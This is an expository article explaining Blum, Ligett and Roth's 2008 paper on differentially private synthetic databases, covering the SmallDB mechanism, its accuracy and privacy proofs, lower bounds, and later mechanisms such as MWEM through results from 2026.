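# Blum, Ligett and Roth's 2008 paper on releasing private synthetic data

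## The problem: answering unlimited questions about private data

*A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (2008), by Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth, is about synthetic databases, which are lists of artificial records that the holder of sensitive data can publish in place of the real ones. They proved that one synthetic database can give accurate answers to exponentially many statistical questions, relative to the number of real records, while revealing very little about any single person. They set running time aside, and their general method is far too slow for databases with many attributes.

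All three authors were then in the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University, where Ligett was Blum's doctoral student. They presented the paper in May 2008 at STOC, the ACM's annual symposium on the theory of computing. A revised version appeared in the Journal of the ACM as *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (2013). The conference paper has a second definition of privacy, "distributional privacy", under which redrawing the whole database from the same population should hardly change the output. The journal article drops this definition and adds a proof that the error has to depend on how complex the questions are. The conference paper uses α for the privacy parameter and ε for the error, and the journal article reverses these to follow the usual convention.

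### Counting queries and differential privacy

Suppose a hospital holds the following records and outside researchers want to study them.

| Patient | Smoker | Over 60 | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Each of the n = 5 records comes from a record domain X, the set of all possible records. With d yes-or-no attributes, |X| = 2^d, so here d = 3 and |X| = 8. A counting query is a question of the form "what fraction of the n records satisfy this condition?" For example, the fraction of patients with lung disease is 2/5.

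Even totals like these can expose a person. Patient 3 is the only non-smoker over 60. If a researcher learns that 2/5 of the patients have lung disease, and that 1/5 have lung disease and either smoke or are 60 or younger, subtraction reveals that patient 3 has lung disease. Deleting names from the table doesn't prevent this. Vadhan (2017) points out in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that an attacker can often identify people by combining the remaining columns with other public data.

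Differential privacy is a definition of what it means to avoid such leaks. It reached its standard form in a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, whose journal version is *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Two databases D and D′ of the same size are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M, meaning a randomised procedure that takes in a database and produces some output, satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε if for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

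Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own coin flips. At ε = 0.1, a typical value in theoretical work, changing one patient's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent. (Some authors, among them Dwork and colleagues in the journal version, define neighbours by adding or removing a record. A guarantee of that kind carries over to changed records with ε doubled.)

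The definition allows others to learn unwelcome things about a person. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. If a private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at risk, but would have concluded this even if she had not taken part.

A weaker version, approximate differential privacy, has a small additive slack δ:

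Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Vadhan interprets δ as a bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publication of the entire dataset. δ must be much smaller than 1/n, because at δ = 1/n the hospital could publish one randomly chosen patient's full record and still meet the definition. Blum, Ligett and Roth proved their theorem for the stricter, pure version, in which δ = 0.

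### Adding noise to each answer

The simplest private mechanism adds random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise depends on the query's sensitivity, the largest change in the answer that altering one record can cause. A counting query, expressed as a fraction of the n records, has sensitivity at most 1/n because altering one patient's record changes the count by at most one.

The Laplace mechanism draws the noise z from a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Moving from one database to its neighbour shifts the true answer to a single counting query by at most 1/n, so the right scale is b = 1/(εn). Shifting the density by 1/n then changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^((1/n)/b) = e^ε, which is the limit in the definition. The loss of accuracy is small with n = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, since the scale is 0.0001, or a hundredth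 of a percentage point, and the noise exceeds five times its scale less than 1% of the time.

With this method, the noise in each answer grows with the number of queries. By the composition theorem, k mechanisms that each satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε₀ jointly satisfy it with parameter kε₀. To keep the total at ε, the hospital must run each query at ε/k, which gives the noise on each answer a scale of k/(εn). In the same example, the scale is one percentage point at 100 queries. At 10,000 queries it is 1, as large as the whole range of possible true answers, which lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed ε, this method therefore stops being informative once k is on the order of n.

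Approximate differential privacy eases the problem. It lets the noise grow with √k, up to logarithmic factors, because the evidence that successive answers give for one database over its neighbour partly cancels out. This raises the limit to roughly n² queries, which is still few for data analysis. For example, a conjunction on 30 yes-or-no attributes is a condition such as "smokes, is over 60 and does not have lung disease". Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^30 conjunctions, about 200 trillion. Even with √k growth, answering them all from 100,000 records would need noise more than a thousand times the width of the range of possible answers.

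### One release for every question

In the interactive setting, the hospital keeps the data and answers questions as they arrive. Blum and colleagues stress that the interactive mechanisms known in 2008 limit the total number of queries across all users, and once that limit is reached, nobody can query the database again. In non-interactive release, the hospital publishes a single output. Anyone can keep computing from that output indefinitely, because nothing computed from a differentially private output alone can weaken the privacy guarantee. A synthetic database is an especially convenient output because researchers can query it just as they would the original.

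Before 2008 there were good reasons to think that an accurate release of this sort was impossible. The main one was a result in Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), published three years before differential privacy was defined. In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, such as a diagnosis. A query is a subset of the people, and its answer is the number of people in that subset whose bit is 1. An attacker who already knows everything else about these people can select such subsets by describing their members instead of naming them.

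Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) set out the argument in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*. Suppose the hospital answers all 2^n subset queries, each with an error of at most αn people. The attacker searches for any list of n diagnoses that fits every published answer to within αn. At least one exists, because the true list fits. The patients whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as healthy form a subset, so the hospital has answered a query about them. The attacker's list gives 0 for that query and the true list gives the size of the subset. Both numbers lie within αn of the published answer, so the subset contains at most 2αn people. The same reasoning covers the patients wrongly marked as ill. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4αn people, so answers with errors of up to 5 per cent of n still reveal at least 80 per cent of the diagnoses.

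This attack takes exponentially many queries. Dinur and Nissim also gave a polynomial-time attack that queries only on the order of n random subsets, but it works only if the error, as a fraction of n, is well below 1/√n, which is about the size of the sampling error for n people.

A release meant to serve every possible analysis seems vulnerable to the first attack, as Dwork and colleagues concluded. They also proved that if each record has d bits, then for every non-interactive private mechanism there are low-sensitivity queries that its output cannot answer with useful accuracy, unless the number of records is exponential in d. They wrote that a non-interactive mechanism has to suit some functions at the expense of others.

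### Fixing the questions in advance

Blum, Ligett and Roth require accurate answers only for a query class C, a set of counting queries that the data holder chooses before the release. The class may be enormous (all conjunctions, for instance), but it does not contain every possible question.

One attack needs answers for all 2^n subsets and the other needs an error below 1/√n, which leaves open the case of very many queries, though fewer than 2^n, with a moderate error. Cohen and colleagues use a simple example to show that reconstruction fails in this case. If the hospital discards a random half of its records and answers from the rest, the largest error over k queries is only about √(log k / n). It can therefore answer exponentially many queries to within 5 per cent, yet no attacker can do better than guess about the patients whose records were discarded. This does not protect privacy,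 because it may expose everyone in the remaining half. Preventing reconstruction is a much weaker requirement than differential privacy, and it was unknown whether any method could achieve differential privacy for so many queries.

The paper's standard of accuracy is "usefulness". A mechanism that turns a database D into a synthetic database D̂ is useful for C, with error α and failure probability β, if for every D, with probability at least 1 − β,

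|Q(D̂) − Q(D)| ≤ α for every query Q in C.

The probability covers all the queries together: except with probability β, there is not a single query in C on which the synthetic database is off by more than α. Nor is there any assumption about where D came from. (Both versions of the paper write δ for the failure probability, which has nothing to do with the δ of approximate differential privacy.)

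### VC dimension and the price of privacy

Blum, Ligett and Roth used the VC dimension to describe how large a class of queries can be answered. This measure is finer than the number of queries and comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data it takes to generalise. The conditions in C shatter a set of records if, for each subset, some condition holds for exactly the records in that subset. The VC dimension of C, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that C shatters.

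For example, let each record be a single number, such as a blood pressure reading, and let C contain every query of the form "what fraction of the readings lie between a and b?" For any two different readings, some interval contains neither, some only the lower, some only the higher, and some both, so intervals shatter the pair. Intervals cannot shatter three readings, because any interval that contains the lowest and the highest also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of C is therefore 2.

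The VC dimension of intervals stays at 2 however many intervals there are. A line with 2^20 possible readings, about a million, has some 550 billion intervals. The VC dimension of a query class C is at most log2 |C|, because splitting v records in all 2^v ways takes at least 2^v different queries. For these intervals that bound is about 39, far above the true value. By contrast, the subset queries in the first Dinur–Nissim attack split n records in every possible way, so their VC dimension is n.

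VC dimension matters because it determines how large a random sample needs to be. A random sample of about VC/α² records, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to ensure that with high probability the sample fraction is within α of the population fraction for every query in C at once, regardless of the population's size. For intervals and α = 0.01, roughly 20,000 records are enough for all 550 billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithms.

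Without a privacy requirement, the amount of data needed to study a population through the queries in C is well understood. Blum and colleagues asked how much larger the database has to be if the published output must also satisfy differential privacy. If D is itself a random sample, a synthetic database close to D on every query in C is also close to the population, with error at most the sum of the sampling error and the error between the two databases. The question is interesting only when C contains at least on the order of n queries, because the Laplace mechanism is accurate enough for smaller classes.

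A related question already had an encouraging answer. In *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2013, first version 2008), Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues studied private versions of ordinary machine learning, where an algorithm sees labelled examples (patients, say, with a note of who had a heart attack) and must output one rule that predicts the label. They showed that a number of examples roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rules is enough to learn under differential privacy, again with no limit on computing time. So nearly everything that can be learned from a reasonable amount of data can also be learned privately. Their algorithm uses a technique called the exponential mechanism to pick a rule at random, with probabilities that strongly favour rules that make few mistakes.

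They had left open whether VC dimension could replace the logarithm in that bound. Blum, Ligett and Roth settled the question with the same technique, but they drew a whole synthetic database at random. It had to be accurate for every query in C, whereas a learner's rule has to predict only one label.

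## How the SmallDB mechanism works

The mechanism starts with a fixed list of every possible database of a certain small size. It scores each candidate by how closely it matches the real data on the queries in C, then picks one at random, with a probability that rises steeply with its score. The proof of accuracy shows that the list always contains a good candidate and that the mechanism seldom picks a bad one.

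The name SmallDB seems to come from Dwork and Roth's 2014 monograph *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, which has a section headed "An offline algorithm: SmallDB". Neither version of Blum, Ligett and Roth's paper uses the name. Blum and colleagues called the algorithm the Net mechanism in 2013, and Ligett calls it the BLR mechanism, after the three authors' initials, in the 2016 lecture slides *Exponential Mechanism, Private Data Release*.

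### A small sample is enough

Take a real database D and draw m of its records at random, with replacement. For a single counting query Q, the sample's answer is an average of m independent values, each of which is 1 with probability Q(D) and 0 otherwise. The Chernoff bound limits the chance that such an average strays far from its expected value, which here is Q(D):

Pr[|Q(sample) − Q(D)| > a] ≤ 2e^(−2ma²).

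The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The sample is therefore off by more than a on some query in C with probability at most 2|C|·e^(−2ma²). If

m = ln(2|C|)/(2a²), rounded up,

this is less than 1. So at least one possible sample of m records matches D to within a on every query in C, since otherwise the chance of failure would be exactly 1.

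The size *m* does not depend on *n* and grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. Squaring the number of queries roughly doubles *m*, and halving *a* quadruples it.

Publishing such a sample would expose the patients in it, so the sampling is only a step in the proof that a good small database exists.

### Nets

Every sample of this kind is a list of m records from X, and there are |X|^m such lists. Whatever the real database is, this collection contains a close match for it. Blum and colleagues built the 2013 version of the proof around this property. They call a set N of databases an a-net for C if for every database D of n records there is some D′ in N with

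|Q(D′) − Q(D)| ≤ a for every query Q in C.

There are |X|^n possible real databases, and n may be in the millions. But each one gives nearly the same answers to the queries in C as one of the |X|^m databases in the net, and |X|^m does not grow with n.

The net is a list of candidates that depends only on X, C and a, so the hospital can write it down without looking at its data. If the list depended on the patients' data, it could reveal information about them.

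### Scoring the candidates

The score of a candidate D̂ is minus its worst error:

score(D, D̂) = −max |Q(D̂) − Q(D)|, taken over all Q in C.

A candidate that matches every true answer scores 0, and one that is off by 0.08 on its worst query scores −0.08. Altering one patient's record changes each true answer Q(D) by at most 1/n, so the largest gap between true and synthetic answers also changes by at most 1/n. The score is therefore only as sensitive as a single counting query, even if C contains billions of them.

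Most of the saving over independent Laplace noise comes from using one synthetic database to fix all the answers together, which exploits the overlap between queries. Ligett gives the extreme case of an analyst who asks the same query k times. If the hospital adds fresh noise each time, the analyst can average it away, so the noise has to grow with k. Repeating one noisy answer k times would work just as well. The queries in a large class also overlap, but in less obvious ways.

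### Drawing a candidate at random

Publishing the candidate with the best score would be accurate but not private. Changing one record can change which candidate scores best, so an output that is certain for one database can be impossible for its neighbour.

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, makes the choice random instead. It is useful when the output is one of a set of separate alternatives and adding noise to it makes no sense, as when a hospital wants to name its most common diagnosis. For SmallDB, each candidate gets the weight

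w(D̂) = e^(εn·score(D, D̂)/2),

and the mechanism draws it with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. With n = 1,000 and ε = 1, a candidate with a worst error of 0.05 is e^25 times as likely as one with a worst error of 0.10, a factor of about 72 billion.

The privacy proof starts from the fact that replacing D with a neighbour D′ changes every score by at most 1/n. Every weight therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of choosing a given candidate is its weight divided by the total weight. The weight can grow by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and the total can shrink by at most the same factor, so the probability grows by a factor of at most e^ε. Adding up over the candidates in any set S gives the inequality that defines pure differential privacy. The exponent includes the 2 because the change affects both the candidate's weight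 and the total. Vadhan leaves out the 2 and gets a guarantee of 2ε.

The database that the mechanism draws may contain a record identical to a real patient's. The privacy guarantee still holds, because the same output would have been almost as likely if that patient's record had been different.

The weights contain n, so the argument treats the number of patients as public. For hospitals that want to hide that number, Blum and colleagues sketched a variant in 2013 that uses half of ε for a noisy estimate of n and the other half for the draw.

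### Why the draw is accurate

Suppose the target error is α and m is chosen using a = α/2. The net then contains at least one candidate whose worst error is at most α/2, and that candidate's weight is at least e^(−εnα/4).

Call a candidate bad if its worst error exceeds α. Each bad candidate has a weight below e^(−εnα/2), and there are at most |X|^m of them. The chance of drawing a bad one is at most their combined weight divided by the weight of the good one:

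Pr[error exceeds α] ≤ |X|^m · e^(−εnα/2) / e^(−εnα/4) = |X|^m · e^(−εnα/4).

This is at most β as soon as

n ≥ (4/(εα)) · (m·ln|X| + ln(1/β)).

Each added patient lowers the weight of a bad candidate relative to the good one by a further constant factor, while the number of bad candidates stays fixed. With enough patients, the good candidate therefore outweighs all the bad ones combined, even if bad candidates vastly outnumber good ones.

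### A worked example

Let the hospital's records have d = 20 yes-or-no attributes, so that |X| = 2^20, about a million. It wants to answer all 3^20 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion queries, with ε = 1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Then a = 0.05, and

m = ln(2·3^20)/0.005, which rounds up to 4,534.

The condition on n becomes

n ≥ 40 · (4,534·ln(2^20) + ln 20) ≈ 2.5 million.

So with 2.5 million real records, the hospital can release 4,534 artificial ones, with at least a 95 per cent probability that all 3.5 billion answers computed from them are accurate to within ten percentage points.

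There are 2^90,680 candidates, or about e^62,855, far too many to score one by one. At the smallest permitted n, a bad candidate has a weight of at most e^(−125,715) and the good one has a weight of at least e^(−62,858), so all the bad candidates together weigh at most a twentieth as much as the good one. Nearly all of the 2.5 million records are needed because there are so many candidates. Cutting the failure probability from 5 per cent to one in a million requires only about 430 more records.

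The Laplace mechanism, with ε split evenly over the 3.5 billion queries, would need about 870 billion records for the same guarantee. SmallDB loses this advantage when there are few queries. For example, 20 attributes have 9,120 three-way marginals (1,140 choices of three columns, each with eight combinations of values), and both methods need about 1.1 million records to answer them.

Comparing SmallDB with an even split overstates its advantage, however. Each record satisfies only 2^20 of the 3^20 conjunctions, so changing one record alters at most about two million answers, and the hospital can scale the noise to that number instead. It can also use a noisy histogram, which Vadhan analyses. The hospital adds noise to the fraction of patients with each of the 2^20 possible records, then answers a query by adding up the relevant fractions. Changing one patient's record affects only two of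 these fractions, so each needs little noise. Standard bounds give the following numbers of records.

| Method | All 3.5 billion conjunctions | 9,120 three-way marginals |
|---|---|---|
| SmallDB | 2.5 million | 1.1 million |
| Laplace noise, ε split evenly | 870 billion | 1.1 million |
| Laplace noise, scaled to the answers one record can change | 520 million | 0.28 million |
| Noisy histogram | 0.3 million | 0.07 million |

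At d = 20 the histogram is the better choice for both classes. But the number of records it needs grows roughly as √|X| = 2^(d/2), because each answer sums errors from more cells as d increases. SmallDB's requirement for conjunctions grows only as d², so SmallDB becomes the better choice for them at roughly d = 30. At d = 40, SmallDB needs about 10 million records, while the histogram needs about 400 million by the same bound.

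### The general bound

Putting a = α/2 into the formula for m gives a requirement of about

n ≈ 8·ln(2|C|)·ln|X| / (εα³),

plus a small term for β. One factor of 1/α comes from the draw and the other two from the size of the sample. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many records. The argument shows that this many records suffice, which leaves open whether fewer would do.

The VC dimension can replace the logarithm of |C|, because a sample with m of order VC·log(1/α)/α² is also large enough. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged and gives the theorem that Blum and colleagues stated in 2008. In the notation used here, it is enough that n is of order

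VC·log|X|·log(1/α)/(εα³) + log(1/β)/(εα).

Replacing log2 |C| with the VC dimension makes little difference for conjunctions on 20 attributes, where it lowers the term from about 32 to 20. For intervals on a line with 2^20 possible readings, the term falls from 39 to 2. Blum and colleagues compared the bound with the number of records a study needs even without privacy, which is VC/α² up to a logarithmic factor. Privacy multiplies that number by about log|X|/(εα).

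The 2013 article by Blum and colleagues also gives a more general form. For any class of queries whose answers change by at most Δ when one record changes, the mechanism achieves error α if

α ≥ (4Δ/ε)·ln(|N|/β),

where N is the net from which it draws. Anyone who finds a smaller net for some class of queries gets a better guarantee at once. (The article puts the size of the smallest α-net in this formula, although the mechanism draws from an α/2-net. For counting queries the slip affects only the constant.)

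Its main theorem for counting queries, Theorem 3.10, has a more serious slip. The theorem states that the error is at most a constant times

((VC·log|X| + log(1/β)) / (εn))^(1/3),

with no log(1/α) factor. The proof first arrives at a condition of the form α³/log(1/α) ≥ R, where R is a constant times the quantity inside the cube root. It then replaces this with α³ ≥ R, on the grounds that α³ ≤ α³/log(1/α). That inequality holds only if log(1/α) is at most 1, which with natural logarithms means an error of at least 37 per cent. At α = 0.01, log(1/α) is about 4.6, so α³ is 4.6 times as large as α³/log(1/α), and the new condition is weaker than the one it replaces.

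The proof as written supports only the 2008 bound, which includes the logarithm. The theorem still holds, because learning theory has a sharper sampling result with m of order VC/α². Using that result instead of the article's lemma removes the logarithm.

### Distributional privacy

Distributional privacy, the second definition in the 2008 paper, is stronger than differential privacy. Blum and colleagues give the example of a region where several hospitals each treat a random sample of the patients with some disease. One hospital wants to publish its data without revealing which hospital the data came from. Differential privacy gives little protection here because it directly bounds only the effect of changing one record. Two hospitals' databases may differ in all n records, and applying the bound once per record allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of up to e^(nε).

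The stronger definition covers this case directly. Take any distribution over records and draw two databases D₁ and D₂ from it, each with n records and each without replacement. A mechanism M satisfies the definition, with parameters ε and β, if with probability at least 1 − β over these draws

Pr[M(D₁) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) = y] for every output y.

The output may then reveal facts about the population, but hardly anything about which sample the hospital had. The definition has to allow for failure with a small probability β, because two samples from the same population can, by chance, look completely different.

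Blum and colleagues proved that this protects individuals if β is small enough, even though it only concerns random databases and permits exceptions. Let D₁ and D₂ be any two neighbours, which between them contain n + 1 different records. Under the distribution that makes each of these records equally likely, drawing n without replacement leaves out one at random. The probability that a first such draw gives D₁ and a second gives D₂ is therefore 1/(n + 1)². If β is smaller than this, the pair cannot be among the permitted exceptions, so the inequality must hold for it. Since D₁ and D₂ were arbitrary neighbours, M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε.

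The proof depends on drawing without replacement. With replacement, the probability of drawing any particular database of n different records would be exponentially small. A mechanism could then publish one such database in full whenever it received it as input, and this failure would be rare enough to fall within β.

The paper uses a query called "mirrored mod m" to show that the converse is false. Each record is a single bit, and the query depends on the number of 1s. As this number increases from zero, the result rises from 0 to m − 1, stays there for one step, falls back to 0, stays there for one step and rises again. For m = 3, the sequence is 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The query's answer is this result divided by n.

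Changing one bit moves the result by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/(εn) is enough for differential privacy. With m = 2/ε, the noise is about half as wide as the range of possible answers, so the output still carries some information. If all the bits are redrawn at random, the count typically shifts by about √n, and for large n the result rises and falls many times over a shift of that size. With constant probability, the two true answers then differ by at least 1/(εn), and some outputs are at least e times as likely for one database as for the other. The mechanism therefore fails distributional privacy for every parameter below 1. It reveals a chance feature of the particular sample that is unrelated to the population.

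Blum and colleagues used differential privacy in the main part of their 2008 paper for simplicity. They wrote that all the proofs there could be adapted to distributional privacy, but did not write out the adapted versions.

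## How accurate private release can be

SmallDB needs on the order of VC·log|X|/(εα³) records, up to a logarithmic factor in 1/α. Every private mechanism needs more records as the VC dimension grows, and every purely private one also needs more as the domain grows. Researchers reduced the α³ to α² within two years for approximate privacy, but not until 2026 for pure privacy.

### The VC dimension

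In their 2013 article, Blum and colleagues adapted the first Dinur–Nissim attack to a fixed query class. Suppose C shatters a set S of 2n possible records, and the hospital's database D consists of n different records picked at random from S. Then for every list R of n records from S, C contains a query that holds for the records in R and for no others in S. The query's true answer on D is the fraction of the hospital's records that are in R, which is 1 only if R is D.

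The attacker chooses the R whose query has the highest published answer. If every published answer is within α of the truth, the published answer for D is at least 1 − α, so the published answer for R is too. The true answer for R is then at least 1 − 2α, which means the attacker's list contains at least that fraction of the hospital's records.

To get a bound on α, replace a random record x of D with a random record from the rest of S. When the mechanism runs on D, the attacker's list contains x with probability at least 1 − 2α. When it runs on the altered database, at most 2αn records on the attacker's list are wrong. There are n records in S that could be wrongly listed, and x is a random one of them, so the list contains x with probability at most 2α. The two databases are neighbours, so differential privacy requires

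1 − 2α ≤ e^ε · 2α, which means α ≥ 1/(2(e^ε + 1)).

The error is therefore at least 0.13 at ε = 1 and 0.24 at ε = 0.1 when n is at most half the VC dimension. The article states this for every failure probability β below 1, but its proof leaves out the runs in which the mechanism fails. Counting those runs lowers the 0.13 to about 0.115 at β = 0.05. The attack uses only the answers, so it works against any form of output, synthetic or not. Approximate privacy hardly helps, because it only adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

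This bound is far below the number of records SmallDB needs. For conjunctions on 20 attributes, which have VC dimension 20, it rules out accurate release only for databases of ten or fewer records.

### The size of the domain

Intervals have VC dimension 2, so the first bound is very weak for them. Yet Blum and colleagues proved that no purely private mechanism can answer all interval queries on real numbers between 0 and 1 with error below 1/2, however many records the database contains.

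Suppose a mechanism could publish, with error below 1/2, the fraction of records that lie between 0 and a, for every number a. Anyone could then find the smallest a whose published answer is at least 1/2. If every record in the real database equals v, the true answer jumps from 0 to 1 at a = v. Because the error is below 1/2, the published answer crosses 1/2 at the same point, so the smallest such a is v.

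A probability distribution can give positive probability to only countably many individual numbers, so for a database of n zeros there is some number v that the procedure returns with probability 0. Replacing one zero with v multiplies the probability of returning v by at most e^ε, so it stays 0. After n replacements every record equals v and the probability is still 0, but an accurate mechanism would have to return v with positive probability. The same argument covers any class that generalises intervals, such as rectangles or halfspaces.

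On a finite domain the chain gives a number instead of an impossibility. The |X| possible results share a total probability of at most 1, so for the database of zeros some v has probability at most 1/|X|. After n replacements its probability is at most e^(εn)/|X|, and it has to be at least 1 − β. Hence

n ≥ (ln|X| + ln(1 − β))/ε.

Private release on a line with 2^20 possible readings needs at least 14 records at ε = 1 and β = 0.05. This minimum is small, but it grows without limit as the number of possible readings increases.

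The proof relies on pure differential privacy, because an additive slack δ lets a probability rise from 0. The first replacement can raise it to δ, the second to e^ε·δ + δ, and so on. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a billion, this upper bound exceeds 1 after 22 replacements, so the proof no longer produces a contradiction.

Mark Bun, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Salil Vadhan's *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) settled much of what happens under approximate privacy for thresholds, which are intervals that start at the lowest value. Release is still impossible over an infinite domain, but the lower bound on the number of records grows only with log*|X|, the number of times one must take the logarithm of |X| to reach 1 or less. This is 5 for both a million values and 2^65,536 values. The paper also gives a mechanism that needs about 2^(log*|X|) records,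 so approximate privacy removes nearly all of the dependence on domain size for this class.

### The median mechanism

The cube in SmallDB's bound arises because the mechanism draws from a list of |X|^m candidates, where m is of order log|C|/α². Later mechanisms changed how they search for a good candidate.

In *Interactive Privacy via the Median Mechanism* (2010), Roth and Roughgarden started from the same kind of list but crossed candidates off instead of drawing one. Queries arrive one at a time. If most of the remaining candidates would answer a query accurately, the query is "easy", and the mechanism publishes the median of their answers. Anyone who has seen the earlier answers could compute this median, so the only new information from the data is that the query was easy. If the query is "hard", the mechanism publishes the true answer with Laplace noise and crosses off every candidate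 that disagrees with it.

Each hard query removes at least 6 per cent of the remaining candidates, and with high probability at least one good candidate is never removed. So if the list starts with |X|^m candidates, there are fewer than 20·m·ln|X| hard queries, however many queries there are in total. Only the hard queries need noisy answers.

Deciding which queries are easy also uses the real data. Roth and Roughgarden averaged e^(−gap/α) over the candidates, where the gap is the distance between a candidate's answer and the true one. They didn't just count the accurate candidates, because one changed record could change how many of them qualify by a large amount. One record changes the average by at most 2/(αn). The mechanism adds noise to the average and compares the result with a random threshold between 0.75 and 0.9. An easy query that clears the threshold by a wide margin uses almost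 none of the privacy budget. A negligible δ covers the rare runs in which too many queries land close to the threshold.

The mechanism needs on the order of log|X|·log³|C|·log(1/α)/(εα³) records, so the requirement still grows with the cube of 1/α, but the queries no longer have to be known in advance. It was the first interactive mechanism to do better than independent Laplace noise. A faster version, which runs in time polynomial in n, |X| and |C|, is always private but guarantees accuracy only for almost all databases.

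### Multiplicative weights

Later in 2010 Hardt and Rothblum, in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, replaced the list of candidates with a single one, which the mechanism corrects as it goes. This hypothesis is a probability distribution p over X, and it starts out uniform. As long as p answers the incoming queries well, the mechanism answers from p. When p is wrong on a query, the mechanism publishes a noisy true answer and updates every record x:

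p(x) ← p(x)·e^(−η·q(x)), then rescale so that the total is 1.

Here q(x) is 1 if x satisfies the query's condition and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. This is the update when p's answer is too high; when it is too low, the exponent has the opposite sign. In the five-patient table at the start, 40 per cent of patients have lung disease, but a uniform p over the eight possible records gives 50 per cent. With η = 0.2 and ignoring noise, one update lowers that to 45 per cent.

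The relative entropy between the real data and p, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, starts at no more than ln|X| and can never be negative. With η = α, each update on a query where p is off by at least α lowers the relative entropy by at least α²/2, so there can be at most 2·ln|X|/α² updates. For 20 attributes and α = 0.1, that is fewer than 2,800, even if the hospital is asked all 3.5 billion conjunctions.

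*A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release* (Hardt, Ligett and McSherry, 2012) turned this into MWEM, a method for queries known in advance. In each of T rounds, MWEM uses the exponential mechanism to pick a query on which p is badly wrong, measures the true answer with Laplace noise and updates p. After the last round, it publishes the average of the successive versions of p. In the earlier worked example, SmallDB uses the exponential mechanism once, on a list of 2^90,680 databases, while MWEM would use it T times, on a list of 3.5 billion queries. In the paper's experiments on real data sets, MWEM was more accurate than existing techniques.

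### Why pure privacy kept the cube

With T rounds under pure privacy, each round gets only ε/T of the privacy budget. Leaving out constants, MWEM's error is

√(log|X|/T) + T·log|C|/(εn).

More rounds bring p closer to the data but make each round noisier. Reaching an error of α takes about log|X|/α² rounds, and the second term is then at most α if n is about log|X|·log|C|/(εα³). This matches SmallDB's requirement, although the method is quite different.

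Under approximate privacy, the noise grows with √T instead of T, and the same calculation gives

n ≈ √(log|X|·log(1/δ))·log|C|/(εα²).

The bound for private multiplicative weights is close to the best possible. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2014) proved in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* that for some large query classes, every approximately private mechanism needs about √log|X|·log|C|/(εα²) records, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

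Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which were designed to trace pirated copies. A fingerprinting code gives each buyer of a film a different string of bits, hidden in that buyer's copy. If several buyers combine their copies, the pirate copy must have the same bit as theirs wherever all their strings agree. The seller can use the code to identify at least one of the culprits from any such copy. If the strings are instead records in a database, rough answers to the question "what fraction of the records have a 1 in this column?" reveal the bit in every column where all the records agree. Rounding the answers therefore produces a pirate copy, and tracing it identifies someone in the database, which differential privacy forbids. Codes for n buyers exist with a length of about n², so publishing the averages of d columns privately, even to within 1/3, requires about √d records, compared with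 about log d without privacy.

For pure privacy, Moritz Hardt's 2011 doctoral thesis, *A Study of Privacy and Fairness*, contains a lower bound on n of order log|X|·log|C|/(εα²), for classes and domains that are large compared with n. This left a gap of a factor of 1/α between the best known lower bound and the n that SmallDB and MWEM needed.

### The conjecture and its proofs

In a July 2021 post, Nikolov and Ullman conjectured that the lower bound was tight, meaning that pure privacy needs only log|X|·log|C|/(εα²) records. They also posed a related question about the root-mean-square error over all queries, which Nikolov answered in 2023. Their first question, about the largest error, stayed open for five years.

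In *Pure-DP Statistical Query Release at the Conjectured Square-Root Rate* (July 2026), Fitzsimons proved the conjecture with a mechanism that is far too slow to run. In *Pure Differentially Private Query Release via Laplace Input Smoothing* (November 2026), Zou gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n, |X| and |C|. Papers from before July 2026 that describe the question as open are out of date, including *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which appeared a month before Fitzsimons's proof.

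| Mechanism | Privacy | Records needed to halve the error | Time polynomial in records, domain size and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallDB (2008) | pure | 8 times as many | no |
| Median mechanism (2010) | approximate | 8 times as many | only with accuracy for almost all databases |
| Private multiplicative weights (2010) | approximate | 4 times as many | yes |
| MWEM (2012) | pure | 8 times as many | yes |
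| Fitzsimons (2026) | pure | 4 times as many | no |
| Zou (2026) | pure | 4 times as many | yes |

(The third column ignores logarithmic factors.)

Both proofs begin with a simplified version of MWEM that takes no noisy measurements. In each round, the exponential mechanism picks a query and a direction, "too high" or "too low", and p moves by a fixed step. Anyone can replay the list of picks, called the transcript, to compute the final p, so only the transcript has to be private.

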